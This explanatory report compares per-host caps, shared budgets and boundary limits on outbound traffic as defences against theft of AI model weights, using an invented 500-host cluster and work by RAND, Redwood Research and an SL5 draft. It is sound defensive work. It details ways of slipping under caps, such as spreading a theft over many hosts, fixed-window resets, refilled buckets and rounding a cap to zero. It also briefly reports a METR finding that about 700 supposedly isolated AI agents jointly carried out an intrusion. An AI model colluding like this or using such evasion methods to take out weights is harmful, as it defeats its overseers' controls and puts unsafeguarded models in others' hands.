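# Per-host rate limits and aggregate egress budgets against the theft of model weights through many machines

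## Model weights, outbound limits and machines that each hold a part

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, and the largest models have trillions of them. To answer a prompt, a computer performs multiplications and additions with these weights. The software that does this arithmetic is small compared with the weights, and good versions are free to download, so anyone with a full set of weights and enough hardware can run the model.

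A copy of a model's weights is worth stealing, if only because training costs so much. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens (fragments of words) before the later stages of refinement, according to the company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek gives its weights away, so nobody needs to steal them. Other developers keep the weights of their best models private, and a thief who copied those would have the result of the training without paying for it.

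A stolen copy of a model also lacks the safeguards around the original. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company tries to keep its stronger models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The measures include classifiers that check traffic in real time, vetting of users exempt from those classifiers, and controls against the theft of weights. The classifiers and vetting are part of Anthropic's service, so they would not apply to a stolen copy running on other hardware, and no developer can recall a copy once it has been stolen.

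The large size of model weights helps the defender. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes (TB). Xia, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Trillion-Parameter MoE in a Box*, give the same size for Kimi K3 and 865 gigabytes (GB) for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Both files take a little over half a byte per parameter because the numbers are rounded. DeepSeek, for instance, stores most of its model at four bits per number. At the sixteen bits that used to be common, Kimi K3 would take 5.6 TB. These open models are useful yardsticks because developers of closed models seldom publish a size. Anthropic refers only to "multi-terabyte model weights".

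A thousand-word answer to a customer is about 6 kilobytes of plain text, so 2 TB of weights is as much data as more than 300 million such answers. Limits on egress, meaning data that leaves a protected environment for any outside network, rely on this difference in size. A link that carries 125 megabytes (MB) a second can transfer 2 TB in under four and a half hours. If the link is limited to 10 MB a second, the transfer takes more than two days, and at 1 MB a second it takes about 23 days. Anthropic lists egress bandwidth controls first among its notable security controls for weights, and says their purpose is to make a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable". The method doesn't protect a small secret such as a password, which fits in a single packet. The limit also can't be zero, because the answers that customers pay for leave the same way.

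This arithmetic assumes one link and one counter. But a frontier model runs on many machines, each with its own network connection, and it isn't obvious where to count outbound traffic. Defenders could cap each machine separately, let many limiters draw on one shared budget, or count at the boundary, the set of links through which all traffic between the protected environment and the outside must pass. Some would use the caps mainly to aid monitoring. These options differ in how well they prevent theft when an attacker controls hundreds of machines and sends a small part of the weights from each. The differences depend on how the weights are spread across the machines.

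### How serving spreads a model over hosts

A host is one server, usually with several AI accelerators (the processors, mostly GPUs, that do the arithmetic) and its own network connection. The weights have to sit in fast memory close to the accelerators, and a large model can need more of it than one host has. The H800 GPUs that DeepSeek used for its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 have 80 GB each, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so a full host of eight has 640 GB. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which don't fit even at one byte each. Engineers therefore split the weights across hosts, in one of several ways, and the part that each host holds is called a shard.

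A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each containing large tables of weights. Tensor parallelism splits every table across a group of machines, so each machine holds a slice of every layer. No machine can finish a layer alone, so the group has to combine partial results before going on. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), which compares ways of running one model on two small machines, reports about two such exchanges per layer at every step.

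Pipeline parallelism splits a model between layers, so each machine holds whole layers, but not all of them. With two machines, one holds the first half of the layers and the other holds the second half, and only intermediate results pass between them.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. Many layers of such a model contain alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro as another model with this design. Because each token needs so few experts, it makes sense to put different experts on different accelerators and send each token to the accelerators that hold its experts.

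Real deployments combine these methods. The best-documented large one is probably DeepSeek's, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes. DeepSeek reads prompts (prefilling) and writes answers (decoding) on separate groups of hosts. The smallest prefilling group has 32 GPUs on 4 hosts, and the smallest decoding group has 320 GPUs on 40 hosts. In the decoding group, each GPU holds one expert, and DeepSeek reserves 64 of the GPUs for the experts that every token uses and for duplicates of the busiest experts. It chooses the duplicates by load and revises the choice periodically, about every ten minutes in the prefilling group. It splits the weights of the attention mechanism, which relates the tokens of a text to each other, only four ways and repeats the set 80 times across the decoding group. With eight GPUs to a host, every host should therefore hold all the attention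 weights. So in practice shards overlap, and their contents change during the day.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes a later DeepSeek arrangement with 18 hosts in a decoding group instead of 40, where each GPU holds two routed experts and a shared one. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a vendor's repost of DeepSeek's own overview, reports a peak of 278 hosts and an average of 226.75 across the whole service, for V3 and its sibling model R1 together, over one day at the end of February 2025. Each group holds a complete set of the shards needed to run its model, which counts as a copy here, so a busy cluster holds many copies at once. Even if all 278 hosts had worked in groups of 18, there would have been fifteen copies, and the true number was presumably higher because prefilling groups are smaller.

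No comparably detailed production layout has appeared for the models of 2026, but tests suggest that each host is holding more data. *WavePP* (2026) ran Kimi K3, which has four times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, on eight Nvidia GB300 GPUs in two hosts. If the split was even, each host held about 780 GB. Accelerators with more memory allow a model to be split into fewer, larger shards, so a defender can't assume that one host holds only a small fraction of the model.

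Traffic among the hosts that together run one copy of a model is far heavier than traffic to customers. In the comparison on two desktop machines, each exchange under tensor parallelism for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, is 8 kibibytes per token. A token is about four bytes of text, so each exchange carries about two thousand times as much data as the text it helps to produce, and there are two exchanges in every layer. A cap tight enough to slow a theft would stop the model from working if it applied to this internal traffic, so an egress limit counts only what leaves the environment.

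### Token buckets

A limiter is the device or program that counts outbound data and delays or drops what exceeds the limit. The commonest design is the token bucket. (These tokens have nothing to do with the word fragments above.) It has two settings, a rate r in bytes per second and a depth b in bytes, and works like this:

1. The bucket holds tokens, each of which is permission to send one byte. It can never hold more than b.
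2. New tokens arrive at the rate r. When the bucket is full, further tokens are simply lost.
3. When a packet of L bytes arrives, the limiter checks whether the bucket holds at least L tokens.
4. If it does, the packet goes out and L tokens disappear from the bucket. If it doesn't, the limiter either holds the packet until enough tokens have come in or drops it.

The depth accommodates ordinary traffic, which comes in bursts. A sender that has been quiet for a while can send a lot at once, but its long-run average rate still can't exceed r.

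How much can leave in a period of length T? At the start of the period the bucket holds some number of tokens x, and x is at most b. During the period at most rT new tokens arrive. Every byte that leaves uses up one token, and the number in the bucket never falls below zero. The bytes that leave therefore can't exceed x + rT, and so:

bytes sent in any period T ≤ b + rT

The bound holds no matter when the period begins. It can't be tightened, because a sender that waits for the bucket to fill and then sends without pause will reach it.

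A link with r = 10 MB per second and b = 100 GB can send at most 964 GB in a day, of which 864 GB comes from the rate and 100 GB from the depth. A transfer of 2 TB needs at least (2,000 − 100) GB ÷ 10 MB per second, or 190,000 seconds, which is just under 53 hours. With almost no depth, it would need between 55 and 56 hours. The depth therefore makes little difference over days, but it accounts for nearly all the data that can leave in the first minute. If the wire is fast enough, that is 100.6 GB, of which the rate contributes only 0.6 GB. When the bucket is full, anything smaller than b can leave at the wire's full speed.

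### Quotas and the moment of the reset

A quota limits the total volume of data sent within a stated period, such as a day. The simplest version uses a fixed window, in which a counter resets to zero each midnight and adds up every outgoing byte. Once the counter reaches the quota Q, nothing more leaves until the next midnight.

Suppose Q is 1 TB a day and the model is 2 TB. A sender can move the whole model in two hours by using all of one day's quota between 11 p.m. and midnight and all of the next day's between midnight and 1 a.m. Each day's counter stays within its limit. The link would have to carry about 280 MB a second, which is not much for a data centre. In general, if each window has length P, a period of length T can touch as many as ⌈T/P⌉ + 1 windows, where ⌈T/P⌉ is T/P rounded up, so the sender can move up to that many times Q. With a daily window, as much as 2Q can leave in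 a period of a day or less, however short the period.

A sliding window closes this gap. Before sending each packet, the limiter adds up everything that left during the preceding 24 hours, and it sends the packet only if the new total stays within Q. No more than Q can then leave in any 24-hour period, whenever it starts. This takes more memory, because the limiter must record when each part of the total left. Hourly totals are a workable substitute for exact times. If the limiter adds the current hour's total to those of the 24 full hours before it, it always counts at least a day of traffic, so any error makes the limit stricter.

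Under a sliding window, the guaranteed delay is shorter than the size of the weights divided by the quota. With a quota of 1 TB a day, the first terabyte can leave in a burst and the second can follow as soon as the first is a day old, so two terabytes take a little over one day. For weights of size S that are a whole multiple of the quota Q, the guaranteed delay is (S/Q − 1) × P, where P is the quota period.

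A token bucket can have the same fault as a fixed window. If its depth equals a full day's refill, b = rP, the bound for one day becomes rP + rP, twice the daily average. A defender can run both kinds of limiter in series, with a shallow bucket to limit bursts and a sliding quota to limit the day's total. Traffic then has to satisfy the stricter of the two at every moment.

### One invented cluster

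The later calculations all use the same made-up cluster so that their results are comparable. It has 500 hosts and serves one model with 2 TB of weights. Fifty hosts together hold one copy, in equal shards that don't overlap.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Hosts | 500 |
| Weights of the model | 2 TB |
| Hosts per copy | 50 |
| Shard on each host | 40 GB |
| Copies in the cluster | 10 |
| Each host's part if all 500 share the work | 4 GB |

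These figures are close to what developers have published. The weights are somewhat larger than Kimi K3's, and the 50 hosts per copy are similar to DeepSeek's 40-host decoding group of 2024. The 500 hosts are just under twice DeepSeek's peak of February 2025. Dividing the weights into neat shards is a simplification.

The last row of the table takes the copies into account. With ten copies in the cluster, every shard exists on ten hosts. If those ten divide the shard among themselves, each needs to send only a tenth of its 40 GB, or 4 GB, and the 500 hosts together still send one complete model. The amount per host doesn't depend on how many hosts make up a copy. If N is the number of hosts, k the number of hosts per copy and S the size of the weights, then a shard has size S/k and exists on N/k hosts, so each host must send (S/k) ÷ (N/k) = S/N. Two hosts per copy, as in the Kimi K3 test,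 would give 1 TB shards and 250 copies, and each host would still need to send 4 GB. Larger shards do, however, let an attacker get more of the model from a single host.

With a limit of 1 MB per second on each host and a bucket of negligible depth, sending the full 2 TB through one host takes 23 days. If the 50 hosts of one copy each send their own shard, it takes about 11 hours. With all 500 hosts sending, it takes 67 minutes, because the separate caps add up. Deeper buckets would shorten the time further, and if each of the 500 hosts started with a full 4 GB bucket, the limiters would impose no delay.

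### How far an attacker reaches

For an egress limit, the useful way to compare attackers is by how much of the cluster they control, rather than by their skill, money or patience. They may control one host, many hosts or the administration of the network itself.

An attacker who compromises one host in the hypothetical cluster has 40 GB, a fiftieth of the model, which is not enough for a working copy. They may also control any limiter that runs as software on that host. In the two-host layout, compromising one host would give them half the weights.

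An attacker who controls many hosts can start to assemble a whole model. This takes at least 50 hosts holding 50 different shards, and every further host lowers the amount that each has to send. Anthropic lists network segmentation, meaning barriers between environments of different sensitivity, as a way to keep intruders from getting this far. It also makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour so that stolen credentials soon expire. Barriers can surround the group of hosts that holds one copy of the model but can't separate its members, because those hosts exchange data at every layer or every few layers.

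An attacker using hundreds of hosts at once must also coordinate them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026 by the AI evaluation group METR, found that about 700 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had acted together in an intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The intrusion was not a theft of weights, and the finding does not show how hard it would be to take over 500 guarded hosts. It is still unwise, given this finding, to rely on an attacker being unable to organise that many participants.

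At the far end of the scale, the attacker controls the accounts and systems that configure switches, boundary devices and the limiters themselves. Such an attacker doesn't need to stay under a limit, because they can raise it, switch it off or change what it counts. Insiders may start with nearly this much control. Anthropic says its protections for weights do not cover sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. It also excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, and roughly ten non-state groups with comparable means. It does aim to stop most other attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. These categories describe who the attackers are and are only loosely related to how many hosts they might control, so a criminal group that Anthropic counts as in scope could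 still hold several hundred.

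## The case for a cap on every host

A per-host cap limits each host's outbound data separately. It works best against the weakest attacker described above, an intruder who controls one host. A cap of 1 Mbit/s (125 kilobytes a second) lets a host send 10.8 GB a day. At that rate, an intruder on one host of the 500-host cluster needs almost four days to send out that host's 40 GB shard. Even if they could collect the other 49 shards over the internal network, sending all 2 TB through the one host would take 185 days.

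The cap is also as close to the data as a network limit can be. A packet has to cross its own host's network interface before it can leave the building by any route, so the cap works even if the defender has overlooked an exit. Each limiter needs only its own bucket and exchanges no messages with other limiters, so a slow network or a failed coordinator can't make its count wrong, and adding more hosts doesn't make each limiter harder to run.

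When a host reaches its cap, defenders know which machine to isolate. A counter further out in the network may not identify the machine, because gateways often replace the addresses of the hosts behind them with their own. Counters on the host also catch short bursts. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance network bandwidth*, the network driver on a rented machine can record that traffic exceeded its allowance even when the standard metrics, which cover one or five minutes each, show nothing unusual.

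### Host caps in practice

Linux, which runs on most servers, has a traffic-control system called tc. One of its tools is a token bucket that queues packets when it runs out of tokens. A new bucket starts full, according to the Linux manual page *tc-tbf(8)*. Its depth can be very small, since the same page gives 10 kilobytes as enough for a rate of 10 Mbit/s on an Intel machine.

Operators of large clusters seldom configure each host by hand. Many use Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs over a cluster in units called pods, and can limit a pod's egress with one line of configuration. Kubernetes' *Network Plugins* still listed this feature as experimental in version 1.35. A network plugin enforces the limit. The standard one, from the Container Network Interface (CNI) project, places a Linux token bucket on each pod's interface. Other networking packages have their own limiters.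 In a test described in Cilium's *Bandwidth Manager*, a pod limited to 10 Mbit/s sent 9.59 Mbit/s to a pod on another host.

These limits apply to each pod separately, so a host with four pods has four of them. Cilium also warns that if an operator runs several replicas of a pod, each replica gets the full 10 Mbit/s. Software often adds replicas automatically when demand rises, which raises the total that the cluster can send.

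A cap can also sit outside the system that runs the workload. One place is the virtual switch, a program that connects the virtual machines on a host to the network. Open vSwitch's *Quality of Service (QoS) Rate Limiting* shows how to limit one virtual machine to about 1 Mbit/s and another to about 10. This switch drops excess packets instead of queueing them, but the same volume gets out either way. Many network cards can do the same in hardware by presenting themselves as several virtual cards, called virtual functions, and limiting how fast each one sends. Placing the limiter outside the workload protects it from an intruder who controls only the workload. When a user asked why the CNI plugin sets its rules on the host's side of the connection, its contributor oOraph (2023) answered in *Dev/exclude subnets from traffic shaping2* that users control the container's side and could edit or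 cancel rules there. An intruder who controls the host can still edit or cancel the rules on the host's side.

Cloud providers cap the bandwidth of every machine they rent out, but at rates meant for sharing capacity. According to Google Cloud's *Network bandwidth*, A3 and A4 GPU machines can send 7 Gbit/s per network card to destinations outside the customer's private network. At that rate, 2 TB would leave through one card in 38 minutes, or through 500 cards in under five seconds. Protecting weights requires a far lower cap.

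### Sparing the traffic between accelerators

If a cap of 1 Mbit/s also covered internal traffic, even a small model would be too slow to use. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so in the two-machine comparison described earlier, each token needs about 4.2 megabits of internal traffic, and the cap would allow roughly one token every four seconds. The host's limiter therefore has to distinguish external from internal traffic, usually by destination address.

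Cloud providers already set lower limits on traffic to the outside than on traffic within the private network. Some Google machines can send up to 3,600 Gbit/s within the private network but only 7 Gbit/s per card to the outside. AWS limits a large machine's traffic through an internet gateway to half of the machine's bandwidth or 5 Gbit/s, whichever is greater.

The standard Kubernetes tools are less able to limit traffic by destination. The documentation for the CNI plugin lists a rate and a burst for each direction but no setting for destination. In Cilium's test, the limit slowed traffic between two pods in the same cluster. oOraph wrote an option to exempt chosen address ranges from the CNI plugin's limit, or to apply the limit only to chosen ranges. The project merged it in April 2024 and removed it that October, saying in its release notes that the implementation "was lacking" and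 that it hoped to bring the feature back. According to Huawei Cloud's *Configuring QoS Rate Limiting for Inter-Pod Access*, the same Kubernetes setting limits traffic between pods there but not external access. An operator who moved an unchanged configuration there from another provider could therefore lose the egress cap.

Cilium also can't enforce its limit on pods whose outbound traffic is subject to a layer 7 policy, a rule that filters requests by their content, such as the web address. These rules are a common security measure, so a defender who adds one may turn off the cap.

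Hosts are easier to cap when their accelerators use a separate network. Accelerators often exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine writes into another's memory without going through the operating system's network queues, so a limit in tc doesn't affect that traffic. If the RDMA network has no route to the outside, the defender can cap the ordinary network card strictly and leave accelerator traffic uncapped. On some machine types, though, RDMA and ordinary traffic share bandwidth, according to Google Cloud, and a cap on the whole card would slow both.

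### What 500 caps allow together

Host caps are much weaker against an intruder who holds many hosts, because no limiter reacts to what passes through the others. Each host can send up to the token-bucket bound, b + rT, in the same period, so N hosts together can send:

N × (b + rT)

Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007), in *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, describe the same problem for a company that wants to limit a service to a combined 100 Mbit/s across ten data centres. If the company sets a limit of 100 Mbit/s at each centre, the service can reach 1 Gbit/s.

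If each host is capped at 1 Mbit/s with negligible bucket depth, an intruder who controls all 500 hosts can send the model in 4 GB parts, one from each host, in just under nine hours. Sending the whole model from one host under the same cap would take 185 days, so the cap is 500 times weaker against an intruder who controls every host.

Bucket depths add up across hosts in the same way. If each bucket holds 1 GB, 500 GB can leave at once, which is a quarter of the model. Each host then has 3 GB left to send, which takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. In general, the delay is (S/N − b) ÷ r, where S is the size of the weights, N is the number of hosts, b is the bucket depth and r is the rate limit per host.

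Buckets of this size are realistic. Calico, another networking package for Kubernetes, gives each pod a default depth of 4 gibibits, according to Tigera's *Configure QoS Controls*. That is 537 MB, or 268 GB over 500 hosts with one pod each. Calico's maximum depth is about 4.3 GB, slightly more than each host's 4 GB part of the model, so at that setting the limit would give no protection against an intruder on all 500 hosts. The default probably suits ordinary web services, where a large burst makes pages load faster and the total doesn't matter.

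A defender can also set a peak rate, which limits how quickly a bucket empties. This spreads the burst over time but doesn't reduce its volume, which the defender can do only by reducing the bucket's depth. With a peak of 10 Mbit/s, a bucket with a depth of 1 GB takes about 15 minutes to empty. In that time, the 500 hosts send about 556 GB, including the data allowed by tokens that arrive while the buckets empty.

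The bound also assumes that the same buckets exist throughout the period. Linux fills a bucket when it creates one, so every restart that recreates the limiter can add another b to the total. Similarly, AWS's smaller rented machines start with the maximum burst credits, which typically let them exceed their baseline rate for 5 to 60 minutes. A cautious defender would count one full depth for each limiter that existed at the start and each one created during the period.

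### Dividing the budget in advance

Supporters of host caps answer the N-fold sum with a static split, which means choosing the total first and dividing it by the number of hosts. If the defender sets an aggregate budget of 100 GB a day for data leaving the cluster, each of the 500 hosts gets 200 MB a day, or about 18.5 kbit/s. The total then holds however the intruder divides the work, and the limiters still don't need to communicate. Sending 2 TB through all 500 hosts takes about 20 days, and an intruder with only one host needs 200 days to send that host's shard.

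The depths have to come out of the same budget. For a budget B over a period T, the condition is N × (b + rT) ≤ B, so the rate on each host can be at most:

r = (B/N − b) ÷ T

With a bucket depth of 1 GB, no positive rate keeps the hosts within the daily budget, because the full buckets alone hold five times that amount. With a depth of 50 MB, the buckets take up 25 GB of the budget and leave 75 GB for the rate, or 150 MB a day per host (13.9 kbit/s). That depth still allows a burst of about 8,000 answers of a thousand words each.

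StarlingX, an open-source cloud platform, uses a static split within one machine. Its *Configure VF Interfaces Rate Limiting Using the CLI* instructs operators to keep the number of virtual functions multiplied by the cap on each within 90% of the link's bandwidth. This limit is meant to avoid overloading the link, but the same arithmetic applies to dividing an egress budget among hosts.

Some tools can't set a share as small as 18.5 kbit/s. Calico accepts rates down to 1 kbit/s, but Huawei Cloud supports only limits at the Mbit/s level or higher, according to its guide, and the usual Linux command for virtual functions takes whole megabits per second. A setting of 0 turns the limit off in that command (Pressman 2018, *man*) and in the newer devlink command (Arch Linux, *DEVLINK-RATE(8)*). A script that rounded 0.0185 Mbit/s down to 0 would therefore remove the cap, and one that rounded it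 up to 1 would let the cluster send 5.4 TB a day, 54 times the budget.

The guarantee also holds only if every cap works. If one host out of 500 has no working cap and can send at 7 Gbit/s, it can exceed the whole cluster's daily budget in under two minutes. A defender therefore needs to keep an inventory of hosts and test each limiter regularly, including after changes to other network rules.

The main drawback of a static split is wasted budget. Raghavan and colleagues point out that ten equal shares of 10 Mbit/s constrain a service too tightly unless its traffic is perfectly balanced across the centres. Traffic from a model may be very unbalanced. Suppose one host in each group of 50 returns the answers for its copy, so that ten hosts carry all the external traffic. Their shares add up to 2 GB a day, which is enough for about 330,000 thousand-word answers, while the full 100 GB would allow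 nearly 17 million. The other 98% of the budget would go unused on hosts with nothing to send, even while customers waited for answers.

But the shares don't have to be equal. The defender could give the ten busy hosts 9 GB a day each and the other 490 hosts 20 MB each, for a total of 99.8 GB. This recovers most of the budget and still needs no communication, but if the work moves to other hosts, someone has to move the allowances too. The busy hosts also become more attractive to an intruder, who could send out a 40 GB shard from one of them in four and a half days.

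Adding hosts also raises the total that the caps allow. If an operator adds 50 hosts, each with the old cap of 200 MB a day, the total rises to 110 GB a day. The operator could lower every cap before adding a host, but Tigera notes that the CNI plugin applies a new limit only after the pod is recreated, and the new buckets may start full. If they do, 500 buckets of 50 MB each allow another 25 GB. Calico applies new limits immediately. Alternatively, the defender could divide the budget by the largest number of hosts the cluster will ever have and never change the caps. DeepSeek's service, which peaked at 278 hosts and averaged about 227, would then have left about 18% of the budget unassigned on an average day, which seems tolerable. A cluster expected to double in size would start with half its budget unassigned.

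### When host caps are enough

Host caps are enough when N × (b + rT) is well below the size of the weights, where T is roughly the time the defender needs to notice and stop a theft. N must count every host an intruder might control at once. The table gives this total for three arrangements, for comparison with the cluster's 2,000 GB of weights.

| Period | 500 hosts, 1 Mbit/s, depth 1 GB | 500 hosts, 13.9 kbit/s, depth 50 MB | 2 hosts, 1 Mbit/s, depth 1 GB |
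|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 725 GB | 28 GB | 3 GB |
| One day | 5,900 GB | 100 GB | 24 GB |
| One week | 38,300 GB | 550 GB | 153 GB |
| 30 days | 162,500 GB | 2,275 GB | 650 GB |

The first arrangement fails within a day. The static split in the second column holds for a week with a good margin but not for a month, so it suits a defender who can expect to find the intruder within days. In a small deployment (third column), such as the pair of hosts that ran Kimi K3 in the earlier test, a cap of 1 Mbit/s on each host would be enough for a month, and the defender wouldn't need a shared budget.

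Host caps can also be enough in a large cluster if few of its hosts need the internet. A host that only exchanges intermediate results with its neighbours can have an external cap close to zero, so the sum of the caps depends mostly on the few hosts that answer customers. But when many hosts have legitimate external traffic and the load moves among them, the defender has to either set caps that add up to too much or divide an acceptable total into shares small enough to throttle customers.

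## The case for one cap at the boundary

A single cap at the boundary avoids this choice. If every outbound byte passes through one limiter, the defender sets the total directly, and whichever hosts are busy can use it. Ryan Greenblatt proposed such a cap in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. It would limit the total data that a developer's inference servers, the hosts that answer prompts, can upload. With a low enough limit, a thief couldn't get the weights out over the network even after taking over every server, and customers would still get their answers.

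Greenblatt expects a developer's best model to produce, over its lifetime, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights, and he suggests several ways to send less of it out. Prompts don't need to go back to the customers who wrote them. The model's intermediate reasoning can usually stay inside, and if the model writes several answers and picks the best, only that one has to leave. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in a neighbouring data centre that has its own upload limit.

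His main suggestion is compression. The developer keeps copies of a weaker model, whose theft it could accept, on both sides of the boundary and trains that model to imitate the strong one. When the strong model writes an answer inside, the weak model predicts each token, and only the information needed to correct its predictions crosses the boundary. The outside copy uses those corrections to rebuild the full answer. Predictable answers therefore use very little of the budget.

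Even if legitimate output still exceeded the size of the weights, Greenblatt thinks a thief would struggle to use much of the allowance. The stolen data would have to replace real answers or pass for them over a long period, and customers would notice if the answers got worse. He also considers an upload limit fairly simple to enforce. A limiter that only counts bytes doesn't need to detect suspicious packets, so disguising the data doesn't get more of it through.

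He estimated about a 25% chance that this approach could cheaply stop any theft that doesn't breach the data centre's physical security. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that compressing output and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence without strong guarantees. Both figures are guesses, and he wrote that he was not a security expert and had spent perhaps 30 to 50 hours on the topic.

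### Why the number of hosts drops out

Let R be the rate of the token bucket at the boundary and D its depth, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the bytes that each of N hosts sends out in a period of length T. Every one of those bytes uses a token from the same bucket, so:

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N ≤ D + RT

Under a single cap with rate R and depth D, sending weights of size S takes at least (S − D) ÷ R, regardless of the number of hosts, N. If the boundary allows 100 GB a day and the depth is negligible, the 2 TB model takes 20 days to leave, whether one host sends all of it or 500 hosts send 4 GB each. With a sliding daily quota instead of a steady rate, the earlier formula gives 19 days.

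Bucket depth counts only once at the boundary, so a 1 GB bucket there shortens the theft by only about 14 minutes. Adding hosts or restarting pods doesn't raise the total, because neither changes the boundary's bucket.

A thief on 500 hosts needs 20 days to take the weights under either a boundary cap or the static split in the previous section, but the boundary cap lets the ten hosts that answer customers in that example use the full 100 GB.

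The boundary cap is much weaker than the split against an intruder on one host, though. That host can use the entire budget, so the intruder can send out its 40 GB shard in under ten hours, compared with 200 days under the split. If the intruder can also collect the other shards over the internal network, stealing the whole model takes 20 days instead of 27 years. A defender can recover some of this protection by adding host caps that are looser than the split's. At 10 GB a day per host, the ten busy hosts could still use the boundary's full budget between them, and one shard would take four days to steal.

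### From RAND's security levels to the SL5 draft

Security specialists were already discussing output limits when Greenblatt wrote. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. "Hardware-enforced limits on output rate" first appear at SL4, which should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. From SL4 upwards, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, keeps weights not in production use on a completely isolated network. Strict transfer rules prevent even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

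Some of the experts RAND consulted thought rate limits would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. They may have had different services in mind, since a cap interferes more with a service that needs to send more data. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, still includes throughput limits among the possible protections for interfaces to weights. Nevo also writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states.

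Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn the output limit into a detailed requirement in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) written for the SL5 Task Force. The Task Force is a non-profit project that brings together staff from AI developers, data-centre operators, chip providers and government. It says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that it wants American AI labs to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. The standard is an overlay that lists what SL5 adds to or changes in NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

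The draft describes a protected network, called the SL5 Network, that contains other protected networks called weight enclaves. The SL5 Network may span several sites but has no connection to any external network. The enclaves contain every system that needs direct access to the protected models, including systems for training, inference and fine-tuning. Two of the catalogue's controls govern what can leave an enclave.

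SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", requires hardware that physically limits the enclave's outbound bandwidth. Thiergart and colleagues want operators to set the limit based on the size of the model and the expected attackers, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long. Operators should also track bandwidth use, watch for unusual traffic and look for hidden data, but the physical limit has to hold even if all of these measures fail. The draft gives no figure for the limit and lists it as an open question.

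SC-7(21), on isolating parts of a system, requires each enclave to stay within one facility. An organisation may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly. Any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that staff carry between sites.

Thiergart and colleagues state that the outbound limit depends on the models being substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the operator needs other controls. To keep the outputs small, an operator can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or process results there before sending them out. For example, the strong model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and less capable models in the outer network could carry it out.

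The draft's cap sits between an enclave and another guarded network, so a thief who got the weights past it would still have to get them out of the SL5 Network. The draft is meant mainly for a lab whose models mostly do the lab's own research. The invented cluster sends its answers straight to customers on the internet, so a cap there would be the last barrier and would have to let all the customers' traffic through. The draft supports the mechanism, but it doesn't establish whether a busy public service's traffic would fit under such a cap.

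### Ways to build a hard cap

SC-7(10) calls for hardware enforcement but doesn't specify a device. One option is a link that can't carry data faster than the cap. Early Ethernet equipment runs at 10 Mbit/s, or 108 GB a day, so sending 2 TB would take at least 18.5 days. Greenblatt recommends slow upload cables because they would delay a theft even if the monitoring and every other restriction failed.

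With a slow link, the defender doesn't have to trust any software, but does have to trust the equipment and the people who can reach it. Most modern network ports support several speeds and choose one automatically or through a setting, so at least one component in the path must be physically unable to go faster. There are also few speeds to choose from. The next standard Ethernet speed after 10 Mbit/s is 100 Mbit/s, at which 2 TB can leave in less than two days.

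A link that is slow in both directions would also slow incoming prompts and software updates. Greenblatt suggests separate cables for incoming data that physically can't carry anything out, though he didn't know how easy they would be to make. An optical fibre with a transmitter only at the outer end would work this way. But ordinary internet protocols rely on the receiver acknowledging what arrives, so either the acknowledgements go out over the slow link and use some of its budget, or the software has to work without them.

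A rate-limiting gateway is more flexible. All outbound traffic passes through this computer or network appliance, and its software applies the limit. Skyhigh Security's *Configuring Bandwidth Control* describes one for web traffic. An administrator sorts traffic into classes, such as streaming media and social networking, and gives each class a minimum and maximum bandwidth and a priority. An AI developer could use similar classes to send answers to customers ahead of routine uploads. To limit the total, the classes would have to cover all outbound traffic, and their maximums would have to add up to no more than the budget.

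A defender who uses a gateway has to trust its operating system, its rules and everyone who can change them. Network management software has the same weakness. NVIDIA's *Enhanced Quality of Service* explains how to use a policy file to limit the rate of physical ports, virtual ports and groups of ports in a cluster network. The setting that points to this file is "null" by default, which disables the feature. An upgrade or reinstallation that restored the default could therefore remove the limits without any physical change to the network. An attacker who controls the gateway can also remove its limits deliberately, as a later section discusses.

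The third option is a dedicated device that only counts, delays and passes on data. It has far less code than a gateway, so an outside team could realistically inspect all of it, and it can work without a remote management connection. The defender still has to trust its manufacturer, its firmware and anyone with physical access to it.

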